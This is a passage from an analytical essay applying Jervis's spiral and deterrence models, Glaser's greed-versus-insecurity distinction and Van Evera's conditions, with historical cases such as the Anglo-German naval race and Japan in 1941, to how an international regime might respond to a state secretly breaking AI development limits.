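Now suppose a threat raises the target's grievance h from 1 to 2. If the threatener stayed at 2, the target would increase its arms to 3 and stop. But the threatener reacts to the increase, the target reacts to that, and they settle at 2.67 for the threatener and 3.33 for the target. The loop adds 0.33 to the target's direct increase of 1.

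The loop matters far more when the two sides react strongly. With k = l = 0.9, each side starts at 10. The same threat would take the target to 11 if the threatener did not respond, but when it does, the target settles at about 15.3 and the threatener at about 14.7. With k = l = 1.1, reaction outweighs restraint, and there are no positive levels of arms at which the two sides settle. Both keep arming until something outside the equations stops them, such as bankruptcy, a settlement or war.

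The deterrence model assumes that the threatener's arms intimidate the target, which makes l negative, while the spiral model assumes that l is positive. With l = −0.5, k = 0.5 and the other constants at 1, the threatener's arms settle at 1.2 and the target's at 0.4. If g then rises to 2, the threatener's arms rise to 2 and the target's fall to 0, as the deterrence model predicts. With l = +0.5, the same increase in g raises the target's arms from 2 to 2.67.

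The main objection to the equations is that they contain no foresight. Each side reacts to the arms the other has now, without considering where the race will end or whether it would be better off stopping. Richardson accepted this and said he was describing what people would do if they did not stop to think. But foresight would not necessarily slow the race. If B expected sabotage in six months, it would speed up today, before the regime had taken any action that the equations could include.

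### The Anglo-German naval race

Germany began building a large battle fleet under navy laws of 1898 and 1900. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who planned it, wanted a fleet so strong that Britain would not risk fighting it and would treat Germany with more respect. Britain balanced against Germany instead of accommodating it as Tirpitz had expected. It launched the *Dreadnought*, which made older battleships obsolete, and settled its colonial disputes with France and Russia.

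The British also often failed to see how their own arms threatened others, as the spiral model predicts. Foreign Secretary Edward Grey told King Edward VII that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain any closer to Berlin. Jervis agrees that the German fleet was an instrument against Britain, but he notes that the British tended to overlook their own navy's ability to seize German colonies and trade in any quarrel.

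Two facts fit the spiral model less well: Tirpitz wanted leverage over Britain as well as safety, and the race slowed before the war. By 1912 Germany was giving priority to its army, and Britain had kept its lead at sea. Supporters of deterrence can credit British firmness for the slowdown, while Richardson would have pointed to the cost of the race. The British minister Richard Haldane went to Berlin that year to discuss limiting the fleets, but Germany wanted a promise of British neutrality in a continental war, which Britain would not give. The disagreement behind the race was therefore partly about who would dominate Europe, and reassurance about ships could not have settled that.

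### July 1914

After a Bosnian Serb assassin killed the heir to the Austrian throne in June 1914, Austria-Hungary attacked Serbia with German support. Russia mobilised, Germany declared war on Russia and France, and Britain joined after German troops entered Belgium. According to the spiral model, frightened governments took military precautions that frightened their neighbours into doing the same. Germany lay between France and Russia and did not believe it could hold off both. Jervis thinks that even if Germany had been content with its position, it would almost have had to plan to defeat one of them quickly.

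Historians disagree about whether Germany was content. In 1961 Fritz Fischer argued that its leaders had made a bid for world power. His main evidence included a list of sweeping war aims that the German chancellor's office drew up in September 1914. His critics replied that a list written after the fighting began cannot show why it began. According to Mises Daily, a publication of the libertarian Mises Institute, Butterfield also rejected the view that Germany alone was guilty and stressed its justified fear of growing Russian power.

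Jervis sometimes calls the spiral model the "World War I model", but he doubts that it explains that war. He suspects that Germany would have fought even if it had known that Britain would join its enemies. If so, a clearer British threat would not have deterred it. He also argues that even if Germany did not seek domination, its power and restlessness made it a menace, and Britain could not safely let it win another European war.

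He does accept that misperception caused the war in one sense, because the governments would probably have held back had they known it would last four years. But that was a mistake about how destructive the war would be, and the spiral model concerns mistakes about other states' intentions. British officials had argued about German intentions before the war. Eyre Crowe wrote a memorandum warning of German ambitions, and Thomas Sanderson wrote a rebuttal. Jervis says it is still impossible to be sure whether the view of German intentions that guided British policy was correct.

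Jervis writes that the British were inclined to believe in the 1930s that Hitler wanted only to correct limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of how they explained the First World War. Their policy was well designed for a Germany with only those aims.

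## Which states fit each model

Jervis reconciles the two models by arguing that they describe different targets, so each can be right about some states and wrong about others.

Jervis (1968), in *Hypotheses on Misperception*, traced the Cold War argument between the two camps to a disagreement about Soviet aims, not to differences in their values, methods or general view of international relations. Spiral theorists such as Charles Osgood and Amitai Etzioni assumed that the Soviet Union was basically content with its position and behaved aggressively because it feared the West. Supporters of deterrence thought it had aggressive aims. Jervis also complained that the spiral theorists gave little or no evidence for their view of the Soviet Union and ignored the many cases that contradicted their claim that using power is self-defeating.

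*Perception and Misperception in International Politics Precis*, Domsalla's study notes on Jervis's 1976 book, quotes Jervis as writing that the other side's intention is a major determinant of a threat's effect. An adviser can therefore recommend threats against one state and conciliation towards another without changing theories. Jervis also tells policymakers to estimate how the target state will respond if they have misjudged it.

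This makes the dispute about State B rather than about theory. But "intention" is an imprecise word for what the regime needs to know. B may intend to keep its cluster because it wants to dominate others, because it fears them, or both, and the original models leave out the possibility of both.

### Greed and insecurity as separate motives

Glaser's *Political Consequences of Military Strategy* (1992) separates two questions about an adversary: whether it is greedy, meaning that it wants to expand for reasons other than safety, and whether it feels insecure. The answers give four combinations, of which the standard models cover only two. The deterrence model assumes a greedy state that feels secure because it knows the state threatening it does not intend to attack it. The spiral model assumes an insecure state that is not greedy. Glaser considers the insecure greedy state the most important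 omission.

Applied to State B, the four combinations suggest these responses:

| State B | Why it runs the cluster | Response to a threat | Response to a concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy and secure | It wants power over others | Stops if the threat is credible and heavy enough | Asks for more |
| Insecure, not greedy | It fears a rival | Hides the cluster and speeds up | Slows down or stops if it feels safer |
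| Greedy and insecure | It wants power and fears a rival | May stop, or may hurry because it is more afraid | Feels safer, but may see a chance to take more |
| Neither | It wants money or prestige, or thinks the limit is mistaken | Often stops, but may become afraid for the first time | Often stops if the offer meets its actual concern |

The deterrence model's threshold shows why a state that is both greedy and insecure is hard to deter. B complies when it thinks the probability of punishment is above (G + L)/(G + C), where G is its gain from violating, L its loss from complying and C the total harm it would suffer from the punishment. Greed raises G and insecurity raises L. If C is 40, a greedy but secure B with a G of 10 complies above 0.2. An insecure B with an L of 10 and no greed complies above 0.25, and a B with both motives complies only above 0.4. If the regime could reassure this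 last B enough to remove its fear, the threshold would fall to 0.2. A smaller threat would then be enough, though the regime would still need one.

The calculation also shows that threats can work on a state that isn't greedy. Glaser avoids the usual term "status quo power" partly because a state with no wish to expand may still start a war to protect itself, and others may need to deter it. Deterrence theory in general makes few assumptions about how expansionist an adversary is, but the deterrence model assumes that the adversary is highly expansionist and that the two sides have few interests in common. So a regime that learned B was afraid rather than greedy would have reason to doubt the deterrence model, but would not yet have reason to give up all threats.

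Frightening B has drawbacks even if B closes the cluster. Glaser argues that insecure states are more dangerous because they compromise less in political disputes, use more confrontational tactics in crises, and have more reason to attack before their position gets worse. B could close one cluster and then be harder to deal with on other issues.

Glaser mentions a possible exception for compellence. A state that wants to make its adversary do something might deliberately increase the adversary's insecurity, then promise to reduce it in return for compliance. An AI regime could do this by threatening B's declared data centres until B closed the undeclared one. B would have to believe the promise and think it could safely wait.

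Both motives vary in degree, and Glaser concedes that a single measure of insecurity can mislead. A state might face a small threat to something vital or a large threat to something less important. For example, B might see a slight chance that a rival's AI could disable its nuclear forces, or a near certainty that its software companies will fall behind. Promises about military uses of AI would ease the first fear but do almost nothing about the second.

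A threat can also change B's policy without changing any leader's mind. Glaser argues that military policy affects the balance of power inside the adversary's government. An ultimatum might discredit the officials who said that B would be safe inside the agreement, or those who said that nobody would notice the cluster. To predict which, the regime would need to know who had argued for what, and an outsider would find that hard to learn.

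### Van Evera's four conditions

In *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, Van Evera asks when punishment works better than inducements. His answer depends on four conditions, two of which concern both what the target is and how it sees itself.

The first factor is whether the target is an aggressor and knows it. A state that knows it has large hidden aims assumes that others know this too, so it takes any concession as a sign of weakness. Threats are safest against such a state, because it is only probing to see whether others have recognised its plans. But some aggressors forget each aggressive act as soon as they have committed it. Van Evera's example is the Germany of Kaiser Wilhelm II, and he thinks appeasement may be safer with such states. Similarly, State B might have built three clusters, and its leaders might remember each one only as a response to something a rival did.

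The second condition is whether the target's claims are legitimate and whether it believes they are. Firmness becomes more dangerous when a state sincerely believes in an illegitimate claim. This could easily happen under an AI agreement that capped new systems but let the early leaders keep theirs. B might claim a right to catch up, and the members might honestly see a clear violation.

A strong state is more likely than a weak one to conclude that its threats won a concession, rather than that others accepted the merits of its claim. A regime can therefore concede more safely to a weak member than to a leading military power.

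The last condition is whether a concession gives the target resources to take more. Permission to train larger systems clearly does. A seat on the inspection body, or help with ordinary trade, adds much less to B's ability to break the limits. If the regime offers B a concession, it should be of this second kind.

Van Evera does not say how to weigh the conditions when they conflict. For example, a powerful state may sincerely believe in an illegitimate claim. Its strength makes appeasement dangerous, but resisting it is also dangerous because it is sincere.

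He also allows for cases in which either approach works and cases in which both make the target behave worse. Both could backfire with Glaser's insecure greedy state, because a threat frightens it and a concession encourages it. A state that is neither insecure nor greedy is the most likely to respond to either approach, because it has less at stake.

Both models can also apply to a single conflict. In notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, Van Evera describes a state that bullies others because it thinks they are cowards, a belief it may have formed when they appeased it. If they resist, a spiral can begin. He expects this kind of spiral to develop more slowly than others, or not at all, because the bully knows it is doing harm and the resistance disproves its belief that they are cowards.

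### Japan, 1941

Japan in 1941 had both of Glaser's motives. It had been building an empire in Korea, Manchuria, China and French Indochina since 1895. According to BU Today's *75 Years Later, Attack on Pearl Harbor Offers Lessons* (2016), its leaders had overreached in China and could not imagine giving up what they had gained.

Japan got about 80 percent of its imported oil from the United States, a rival, according to Defense Media Network's *The "Noose Around Japan's Neck"*. The United States ended its commercial treaty with Japan in January 1940 and later restricted other exports. In July 1941, as Japanese forces moved into southern Indochina, Washington froze Japan's assets, and oil shipments stopped. Japan's military leaders estimated that their reserves would last two years at most.

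The embargo on Japan was close to the bargain Glaser describes for compellence. It made Japan less secure, and Japan could get relief by withdrawing from territory it had taken. Instead, Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December.

Greed explains why Japan was in Indochina and why it would not accept the terms for renewed oil supplies. It explains less well why Japan attacked a country that its leaders knew was much better able to fight a long war. Fear helps explain the attack, because every month of waiting used up oil, which gave leaders who thought war was likely a reason to fight soon. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *No Deterrence, Just Blowback* describes Japan's choice as between economic catastrophe and a potentially devastating war, and calls the attack a failure of deterrence despite credible threats.

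Record (2009), in *Japan's Decision for War in 1941*, finds mistakes on both sides. The Americans underestimated how much fear and honour influenced Japanese calculations, and they expected too much of sanctions. The Japanese underestimated American unity and resolve and thought their own fighting spirit could make up for inferior resources. Neither model covers the whole case, because the Japanese errors resemble those in the deterrence model and the American errors resemble those in the spiral model.

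Lehmann (2009) makes the case look less like a misunderstanding. He argues that American policy towards Britain and the Netherlands had made Japan dependent on the United States for oil, and that the embargo deliberately exploited that dependence, following from a policy dating from just after the First World War. If he is right, Japan had good reason to think the United States was using Japan's economic weakness against it. That would fit Jervis's view that the two countries' goals were already incompatible, although an accurate fear can still push a state into war.

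Japan's fear may also have come partly from its own expansion. Glaser, citing a study of the Japanese wartime leader Tojo Hideki, suggests that a state with poor judgement may justify greedy actions as necessary for its safety and come to believe the justification. It may also fail to see that its conquests provoked the alliances it fears. A threatener who dismissed such fear as an excuse would be right about its origin but could still misjudge what the state would do next.

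A safe policy for 1941 is hard to find even in hindsight. Continued oil supplies would have helped Japan fight in China, so Van Evera's condition about resources counts against that concession. The embargo gave Japan a deadline and no way out that its leaders could accept. A narrower demand, perhaps oil in return for leaving Indochina, might have removed the deadline, but the war in China would have continued.

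Under an AI regime, cutting off B's chips would leave it more time to consider an offer than cutting off its oil would, because a cluster does not use up chips the way a navy uses up oil. But if B thought a rival was a year from a decisive lead, it would have a deadline regardless of its chip supply.

### Reasons for breaking an AI limit

A government that seeks *dominance* fits the deterrence model most closely. It wants a system that will let it coerce others, and a credible threat to disable the cluster takes away what it hopes to gain. The regime would still have to check whether B wants dominance because it thinks only the leader will be safe. If so, B is also insecure, and losing the cluster would frighten it as much as disappoint it.

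If B acts from *fear that a rival is cheating*, a threat aimed at B alone confirms that the agreement is dangerous for it. But B might welcome firm enforcement against the rival. B would have less need for a secret cluster if inspectors visited the rival's sites and shared their findings, and if the regime promised every member the same punishment. For this kind of state, even enforcement may matter more than severe threats.

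*Economic gain* is a selfish motive but not necessarily greed in the sense used here, because B may have no wish to control anyone. The regime could dissuade B either by imposing sanctions that cost more than the cluster earns or by giving B a share in the profits of permitted AI. But if the regime paid B, other members would learn that violations bring offers.

A government might also want *prestige*, such as from being the first to build a famous system. A public ultimatum makes yielding humiliating, so it can make the cluster more valuable to the leaders who built it. A private demand would be less humiliating to accept. The regime might also offer recognition that does not depend on the forbidden work, for instance by placing an international laboratory in B, although that may not satisfy a government that wants to be first.

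When B is *shielding a national company*, B's government may have no strong view about the AI. It may want to protect jobs or owe the company's owners a favour. A threat against the whole country could work quickly, because it would hurt people who gain nothing from the cluster, but it could also make defending the company a national cause. Penalties aimed at the company and its suppliers would reduce that risk, unless the government covered the company's losses.

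*A sincere belief that the forbidden AI is safe* is the motive that fits the two models worst. B's scientists have tested the system and think the limit is based on a mistake. B does not want to dominate anyone and did not fear the other members when it started. It may well stop if the threatened penalty is severe enough. But the threat is not evidence that the system is dangerous, so B would still think it was right and would have a reason to start again once the pressure eased.

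The threat might also create a new fear. If B's leaders think the system is plainly safe, they may doubt that the regime is really worried about safety. They may decide that its members are using safety as a pretext to hold B back. A state that began with neither greed nor insecurity would then behave like the frightened state in the spiral model.

Van Evera advises that appeasement may be safer with sincere believers. That advice is much weaker here, because the regime may think the training run is dangerous in itself. In the older disputes, conceding to a state that wanted nothing more would have ended the problem. If the regime is right, conceding to a well-meaning B could cause the accident that the limits exist to prevent.

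The regime would do better to pair its threat with a way for B to make its case, such as joint tests or a technical panel with the power to change the limit. B would pause the run while the panel worked. This would be useful if B turned out to be right, and it would help to show that safety was the regime's real concern. B could still hold a self-serving belief, because a government that stands to gain from a system has an incentive to think it safe, much as a greedy state can convince itself that it is acting in self-defence.

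### How American and Chinese analysts classify each other

Glaser (2024) explains in *Fear Factor* that the right policy toward a rival depends on whether the rival is greedy or insecure. If China is greedy, the standard advice to the United States is to deter it by strengthening American military advantages, communicating resolve, and weakening China economically and politically. If China is insecure, the United States faces the security dilemma, and the solution is less simple.

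Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, treat China as greedy. Writing for an American policy institute, they say that China has "revisionist intentions", meaning it wants to change the world order, and is planning to invade Taiwan. They say China favours international limits on AI because it intends to cheat while the United States obeys, and because it is behind and would benefit from slowing everyone else down. They want the United States to refuse such limits and deny China and its allies advanced AI technology as broadly as possible.

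Only the first of their reasons points to greed. A frightened state that was behind would also want a limit on the leader. Dodge and Hochberg cite China's conduct under trade agreements as evidence that it would cheat, and they compare that conduct with Germany's under the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet Union's under nuclear arms control. China's trade record is relevant to whether it would keep a promise, but less relevant to why it would break one. China might cheat to get ahead or because it assumed that the Americans were cheating too.

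In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, an article published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, Xiao (2025) says that the AI competition between the United States and China has many features of Herz's security dilemma, with fear on both sides. In Xiao's account, China's rise and its investment in high technology made American policymakers fear for their country's global leadership, and they responded with export controls and limits on investment. Xiao says China sees these measures as attempts to contain its AI development, preserve American hegemony and deny China its legitimate right to technological progress.

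Xiao therefore presents China as a security-seeking state and reports a Chinese view of the United States as closer to a greedy one. The article explains how American actions look from China, but it does not test whether China has aims it would still pursue if it felt safe. Dodge and Hochberg would regard those aims as the central issue. Their own advice gives some support to the Chinese view of the United States, since they want it to keep "technical overmatch" and do not expect China to cooperate.

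Criticism of the American view also comes from outside China. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay, says that the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian and have little or no connection to its military. The essay blames the race on the belief that whoever first builds human-level AI will gain a decisive strategic advantage. Each government then fears what the other will do with that advantage. But the companies' civilian status is weak evidence of the government's aims, because the government could later put their systems to military use. Dodge and Hochberg likewise say that AI for weapons is indistinguishable from AI for ordinary business.

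The two readings diverge widely over Taiwan, where factories make many of the most advanced AI chips. Dodge and Hochberg treat China's plans for the island as evidence of expansionist goals. The Cairo Review article warns that Beijing might make a move against Taiwan that it would not otherwise have considered, because it believed American companies were close to human-level AI and feared the result. Beijing also regards Taiwan as part of China, so it would not think of itself as an aggressor there. In Van Evera's terms, it could be an aggressor that does not know it is one, the type he is least willing to threaten.

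A country can also be greedy about one issue and frightened about another. China might be determined to take Taiwan yet want an AI agreement only for protection against an American lead. The United States might want to keep its lead for profit and influence while also fearing what China would do with one. Those enforcing an AI agreement would have to judge the motive behind each violation, because judging by the country's foreign policy as a whole might mislead them.

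### A small state outside the agreement

Suppose a smaller state never joined the agreement and now hosts a large training cluster. Foreign investors paid for it, and the government likes the revenue. The enforcement regime tells the state to shut the cluster down or lose its supply of chips.

The state has broken no promise, so it will probably think its position is legitimate. It may see an ultimatum as an attempt by large countries to impose rules it had no part in writing. Under Van Evera's second condition, this is a reason to be careful with threats and punishment, even if the members are sure the danger from the cluster justifies them.

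His condition about strength makes rewards safer to offer to a small state than to a major power, because a small state is unlikely to think it frightened the regime into a concession. If the state wants revenue, membership with access to permitted computing power may be enough. If it built the cluster because it fears a larger neighbour, it may want a promise of protection, and computing power would be a poor substitute. A small state can also be greedy, for example if it wants to dominate a still weaker neighbour, which would give the regime more reason to rely on a threat.

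A small state's motives matter even though the regime could probably force most small states to comply, since they depend on imported chips and have little means of retaliation. A powerful ally could supply the chips or promise to defend the site, and the regime would then be threatening the ally as well. Paying the first host generously might also lead some other non-members to start a cluster in order to receive an offer, while threatening it might lead those that already felt unsafe to look for a protector before buying their first chips.

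## Which situations favour each model

State B's government mainly fears its rivals, though it would also like some advantage over them. Even if these motives stay the same, its response to a threat can change with its circumstances, such as how easily others could destroy its cluster or how soon a rival could pull ahead. In his 1978 article on the security dilemma, Jervis asked "why are we not all dead?" if states have so many reasons to fear one another, and he looked for the conditions that ease or worsen those fears.

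### Jervis's four worlds

Jervis gives the most weight to two conditions. One is whether offence or defence has the advantage, meaning whether it is easier to destroy another army and take its land than to hold one's own. The other is whether outsiders can tell preparations for attack from preparations for defence. Together they produce four possible worlds:

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
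|---|---|---|
| **Attack and defence look alike** | Peaceful states arm like aggressors and may strike first | Peaceful states alarm one another but can still all be fairly safe |
| **Attack and defence look different** | Peaceful states can show that they are peaceful, but aggression may pay | Peaceful states are safe, and aggressors reveal themselves by arming |

Arms races slow when defence has the advantage. If a dollar spent on defence offsets more than a dollar spent on attack, each side can respond to the other's build-up with a smaller one, and the race levels off. In Richardson's equations, this corresponds to weak reactions on both sides. Separately, if striking first gives a state an advantage, a crisis can turn into a war that neither side wanted.

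When attack and defence look different, peaceful states can recognise one another, and all of them get a warning when an aggressor begins to arm. Jervis largely agrees with the British foreign secretary John Simon that some weapons are clearly offensive or defensive, even if nobody can draw a fine line between the two. A fort cannot invade anyone, for example, while heavy mobile guns are especially useful for breaking through forts. Simon was replying to the Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga, who said between the world wars that a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Many diplomats shared Madariaga's doubt.

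Beliefs matter as much as technology. Jervis thinks Europe before 1914 came close to the most dangerous of the four worlds because its leaders expected whoever attacked first to win quickly. In fact, trenches and machine guns gave defence an overwhelming advantage. He argues that if the leaders had understood this, they would have been in the safest world.

### Offence and defence in AI

For an AI regime, the balance between offence and defence matters both in attempts to disable AI projects and in any war that states might fight with the help of AI.

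*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) gives five partly conflicting accounts of a race to artificial general intelligence, a system that can do most important tasks at least as well as people. Karl Mueller's paper in the collection deals with attacks on AI projects. An attacker could target data centres, power lines, software or individual researchers, and some of these attacks would cost very little. The defender has to pay for protection in advance, and a single weak point may make the rest of that protection useless. This suggests that offence has the advantage, although Mueller adds that the American AI industry is already large and varied enough to be hard to cripple. State B, with a single undeclared cluster, would be much more exposed.

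James Fearon guesses that AGI would favour defenders in war by making weapons more accurate, because attackers have to cross open ground. Cyberattacks might also favour defenders if both sides were good at them, since neither could be sure its equipment would work on the day of an invasion. But if only one side were good at them, conquest could become easier for a time.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) examine what would follow from the opposite assumption, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. They define superintelligence as AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks, and they do not claim that the assumption is true. It would hold only if the leader's military power jumped too quickly for rivals to keep up and the leader could undermine their nuclear deterrents. If AI improved weapons only gradually, other states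 could maintain rough parity.

If Fearon's view of the offence-defence balance is right, AI development belongs in one of the two safer worlds, where defence has the advantage. If the assumption that Katzke and Futerman examine is right, it belongs in one of the two worlds where offence has the advantage. In either case, which of the two worlds applies depends on how well outsiders can tell a dangerous AI project from a harmless one.

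### The dispute over distinguishability

Katzke and Futerman think outsiders could easily distinguish a superintelligence project from civilian AI, and they expect it to be separate from the rest of the economy. In their view, arms control agreements have historically succeeded under these conditions. The project would also need so many resources that it would be unlikely to stay secret.

In *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, a University of Oxford thesis, Kot (2025) argues that low distinguishability is driving the competition between the United States and China. Kot thinks distinguishability depends on a country's political and economic system as well as on the technology. Foreigners have more reason to expect a civilian technology to end up in the armed forces if the government can direct private companies, or if civilian and military industries are closely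 linked.

Kot's evidence is the history of American export controls on China since the 1990s. For years the United States approved exports for civilian use and refused those that would directly and significantly strengthen the Chinese military. As China's government, companies and military became more closely connected, American officials found that distinction harder to maintain. In October 2022 they restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to the whole country.

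The history is consistent with Kot's argument, but some analysts thought the 2022 controls were meant to hold back China's economy. In that case, the United States might have imposed them even if it could have identified every military user. Kot also warns that a single case is a weak basis for a general theory.

Kot disagrees with Katzke and Futerman less than it seems, because they are describing different things. A superintelligence project might stand out even if ordinary AI could not be sorted into civilian and military uses. State B's cluster falls somewhere between the two. Miles Brundage thinks governments can track large concentrations of chips, because few companies make chips and large data centres use a lot of power. But he doubts that anyone could tell from outside whether the chips are doing authorised work.

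A regime could therefore limit the size of clusters more easily than what they are used for, although B could hide some chips by renting them abroad.

If the regime could not see the purpose of a cluster, it would probably guess it from the number of chips. Jervis describes a similar guess at the 1930 London naval conference. The United States wanted to hold Japan to 60 percent of American strength in heavy cruisers, and Japan wanted 70 percent. A Japanese spokesman said the difference would let the Americans attack, so his people would suspect that they wanted to. Similarly, if B's known industries could use 60,000 chips and B had 100,000, others would wonder what the other 40,000 were for. B might only want a reserve in case of an embargo. Jervis cautions that such guesses are often wrong.

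### How much inspectors can see

*Dual Use Deception*, by Vaynman and Volpe, studies how technologies with both civilian and military uses affect cooperation between states. They later applied this work to AI in the 2025 collection. Besides distinguishability, they consider integration, meaning how far a technology has spread through a country's economy and armed forces.

When distinguishability is low, inspectors have to look closely to find a violation, and when integration is high, looking closely shows them much more than the violation. States can often cope with just one of these problems. For example, nuclear inspectors need intrusive access, but they learn little about a country's conventional forces by visiting a power plant. AI has both problems, which puts it in what Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone" for arms control.

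Brundage cites Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) for the underlying difficulty, which is that monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it endangers the state. Suppose inspectors need to see 60 percent of B's computing records to be confident that B is complying, but B can safely show only 40 percent. No inspection scheme will satisfy both requirements. Low distinguishability raises the share that inspectors need to see, and integration lowers the share that B can safely show.

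A threat to disable B's clusters can widen this gap, because the regime could use what inspectors learn to choose targets. The share that B can safely show might then fall from 40 to 20 percent. Sanctions have less of this effect, because a regime can stop selling chips to a data centre's owner without knowing the centre's layout.

Technical measures could narrow the gap. Brundage suggests hardware that could confirm certain facts about an AI system without exposing the rest. Governments can also make military and civilian uses of a technology easier to tell apart. Vaynman and Volpe note that in the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in the same way. By the 1970s they had put the missiles in remote underground silos to protect them, while the space rockets stayed above ground. For AI, Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and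 companies require digital markings or separate hardware for military systems. A cheating state could leave the markings off, so the regime would still have to check unmarked systems.

Such measures would make B more likely to behave as the deterrence model predicts. If inspectors can recognise forbidden work, B is more likely to be caught when it cheats and less likely to be punished when it complies. When forbidden work is hard to tell from permitted work, deterrence is weaker on both counts and an innocent B is more afraid.

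### A lasting advantage for the first to succeed

According to Jervis, the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else. A state can wait to see what others do if it could survive being cheated, but otherwise it has to react to the first ambiguous sign. American officials disagreed about whether the United States could afford to wait when they considered a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of the programme thought that the country would remain safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead, while supporters thought that catastrophe would then be "all but certain".

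The deterrence calculation shows how much this matters for State B, even when B's motives stay the same. As before, B gains 10 from its cluster and loses 40 if the regime punishes it. Suppose B would also lose 100 if a rival gained and exploited a lasting lead. If B sees a 10 percent chance that complying will allow this, its expected loss from complying is 10, and it complies if the probability of punishment is above 0.4. If B puts the chance at 30 percent, the threshold rises to 0.8, and at 40 percent, no punishment of this size can deter B. But if the rival's lead were temporary and B would lose only 20 from it, a 40 percent chance of exploitation would give a threshold of only 0.36.

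B would have reason to doubt a promise from the regime that nobody will exploit B's restraint. Jervis notes that leaders cannot bind their successors, and a lasting advantage would outlive the government that made the promise. Once a rival had that advantage, B would also have few ways to punish a broken promise. The promise would be easier to believe if B kept some protection of its own, such as a secure nuclear force or the right to resume work as soon as inspectors caught another member cheating.

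If B were about to gain a lasting advantage, the regime too would lose by waiting and might have to act on incomplete evidence. Katzke and Futerman think a state in the regime's position might risk a limited attack on data centres or chip factories, hoping the war would stay small. They see this risk as an argument for cooperation, because they expect each state to prefer mutual restraint if it can trust the others.

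Fearon doubts that any AI system would give its owner this kind of advantage over a state with nuclear weapons. A successful first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads at almost the same time, and nobody could rehearse it. The target could also add decoys or find other ways to deliver its weapons. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion. Fearon therefore thinks the fear of a rival reaching AGI first does not justify panic or preventive attacks.

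If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed B could comply with much less to fear than a B without nuclear weapons. But it would also have less to fear from the regime, which would hesitate to attack it. Fearon's argument would also reassure B's leaders only if they believed it. Mueller argues that the stability of the race depends on what leaders expect from AGI, whether or not they are correct, so he advises a leading state not to exaggerate what AGI can do for its armed forces.

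The first to reach AGI may also not stay ahead for long. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let American companies get there first, then copy their work and put it to better use. If B followed that strategy, it would not need to race in secret, and sabotaging the leader would only delay the technology it hoped to copy.

### Speed

Even a regime with a credible threat may act too late. Suppose B needs nine months to finish its training run, and the regime discovers the cluster after three. The regime issues an ultimatum, then needs two months to agree on a response and two more to carry it out. If B continues at the same pace, the regime can disable the cluster in month seven, two months before the run ends. But if the ultimatum leads B to add chips and skip safety tests, B might halve its remaining six months and finish in month six, a month before the regime can disable the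 cluster.

A regime whose members had agreed on the response in advance could act in month five. That would still be in time, but B would have less than a month to comply before the regime had to begin. A longer deadline would be fairer to a frightened government, but it would also give a greedy government time to finish.

B might have faster options than finishing early. Vaynman and Volpe expect that states could convert some civilian AI systems to military use in hours rather than months. B could perhaps move its forbidden work to declared machines while the regime was still monitoring the undeclared ones. Brundage adds that the balance between AI developers already shifts within weeks or months, while governments took years to negotiate and carry out earlier arms control agreements.

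Fearon gives a reason to expect more time. A new idea for a weapon still needs factories, trained people and thousands of small decisions before an army can use it. If the regime is worried about B's future weapons, it may therefore have months or years to act after the training run ends. It doesn't have that extra time if it fears that the AI system itself will escape control.

How much delay B can tolerate depends on the gap between competitors, and estimates of that gap depend on what one measures. In 2026, Bessent guessed that China was many years behind in chips. In 2025, Vaynman and Volpe predicted that the major powers would reach AI milestones with no substantial time gap between them. They cited the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models competed well with Western ones despite export controls.

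If B led its nearest rival by six months, it would lose most of its lead by pausing for a four-month inspection, unless the rival paused too. With a three-year lead, it could accept the same pause fairly easily. A short gap therefore makes it harder for a leading state to comply alone, but it also makes falling behind less frightening, because no leader stays far ahead. B would be in the most dangerous position if it were too far behind to catch up before a rival gained a lasting advantage but could still damage the rival's project.

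### The period before general AI

Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when states know it may be coming but cannot tell how close anyone is. Governments may misjudge their rivals' abilities and intentions. She compares this period to the early nuclear age, from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She concludes that faster development could be safer if states could observe one another's progress. AGI might then help governments predict how others would interpret their actions.

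Kreps's argument relies on the assumptions that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, so slow development would mean a long period of uncertainty, and that governments will be able to see test results, the scale of training runs and other signs of progress. She acknowledges that a state which opens up while its rival stays secret could put itself at a disadvantage. She also accepts that partly developed systems could reinforce leaders' mistakes or produce false information in a crisis.

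Brundage makes nearly the opposite argument in the same collection. He thinks the speed of the race is itself the danger, because companies and governments cut corners on safety to stay ahead. He also expects AI to do almost all economically valuable computer work better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027, which would make the uncertain period short. Nuclear rivals had decades to develop ideas such as mutual deterrence and to set up military contacts, and even the hotline between Washington and Moscow came only after the Cuban missile crisis. This weakens Kreps's comparison, since it suggests that communication and experience, rather than faster progress in weapons, made the nuclear age safer.

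Fearon also thinks that a shorter path to AGI could be more destabilising, because governments would be more likely to panic. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that uncertainty can restrain states, because a government that does not know how large its lead is, or how long it will last, has less reason to gamble on using it.

Kreps's argument is a problem for any regime that limits AI development, because a limit would prolong the period she fears. A halt lasting decades, such as the one Barnett and Scher propose, would be especially dangerous if every member suspected the others of secret progress. Reliable inspection during the halt would remove much of the uncertainty that worries her. The length of the period therefore seems to matter less than how much states can see of each other's AI development.

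### Effects on State B

These situations can occur together and favour different models. In each row of the table, B's motives and the other circumstances stay the same.

| Situation | Effect on State B | Direction of the prediction |
|---|---|---|
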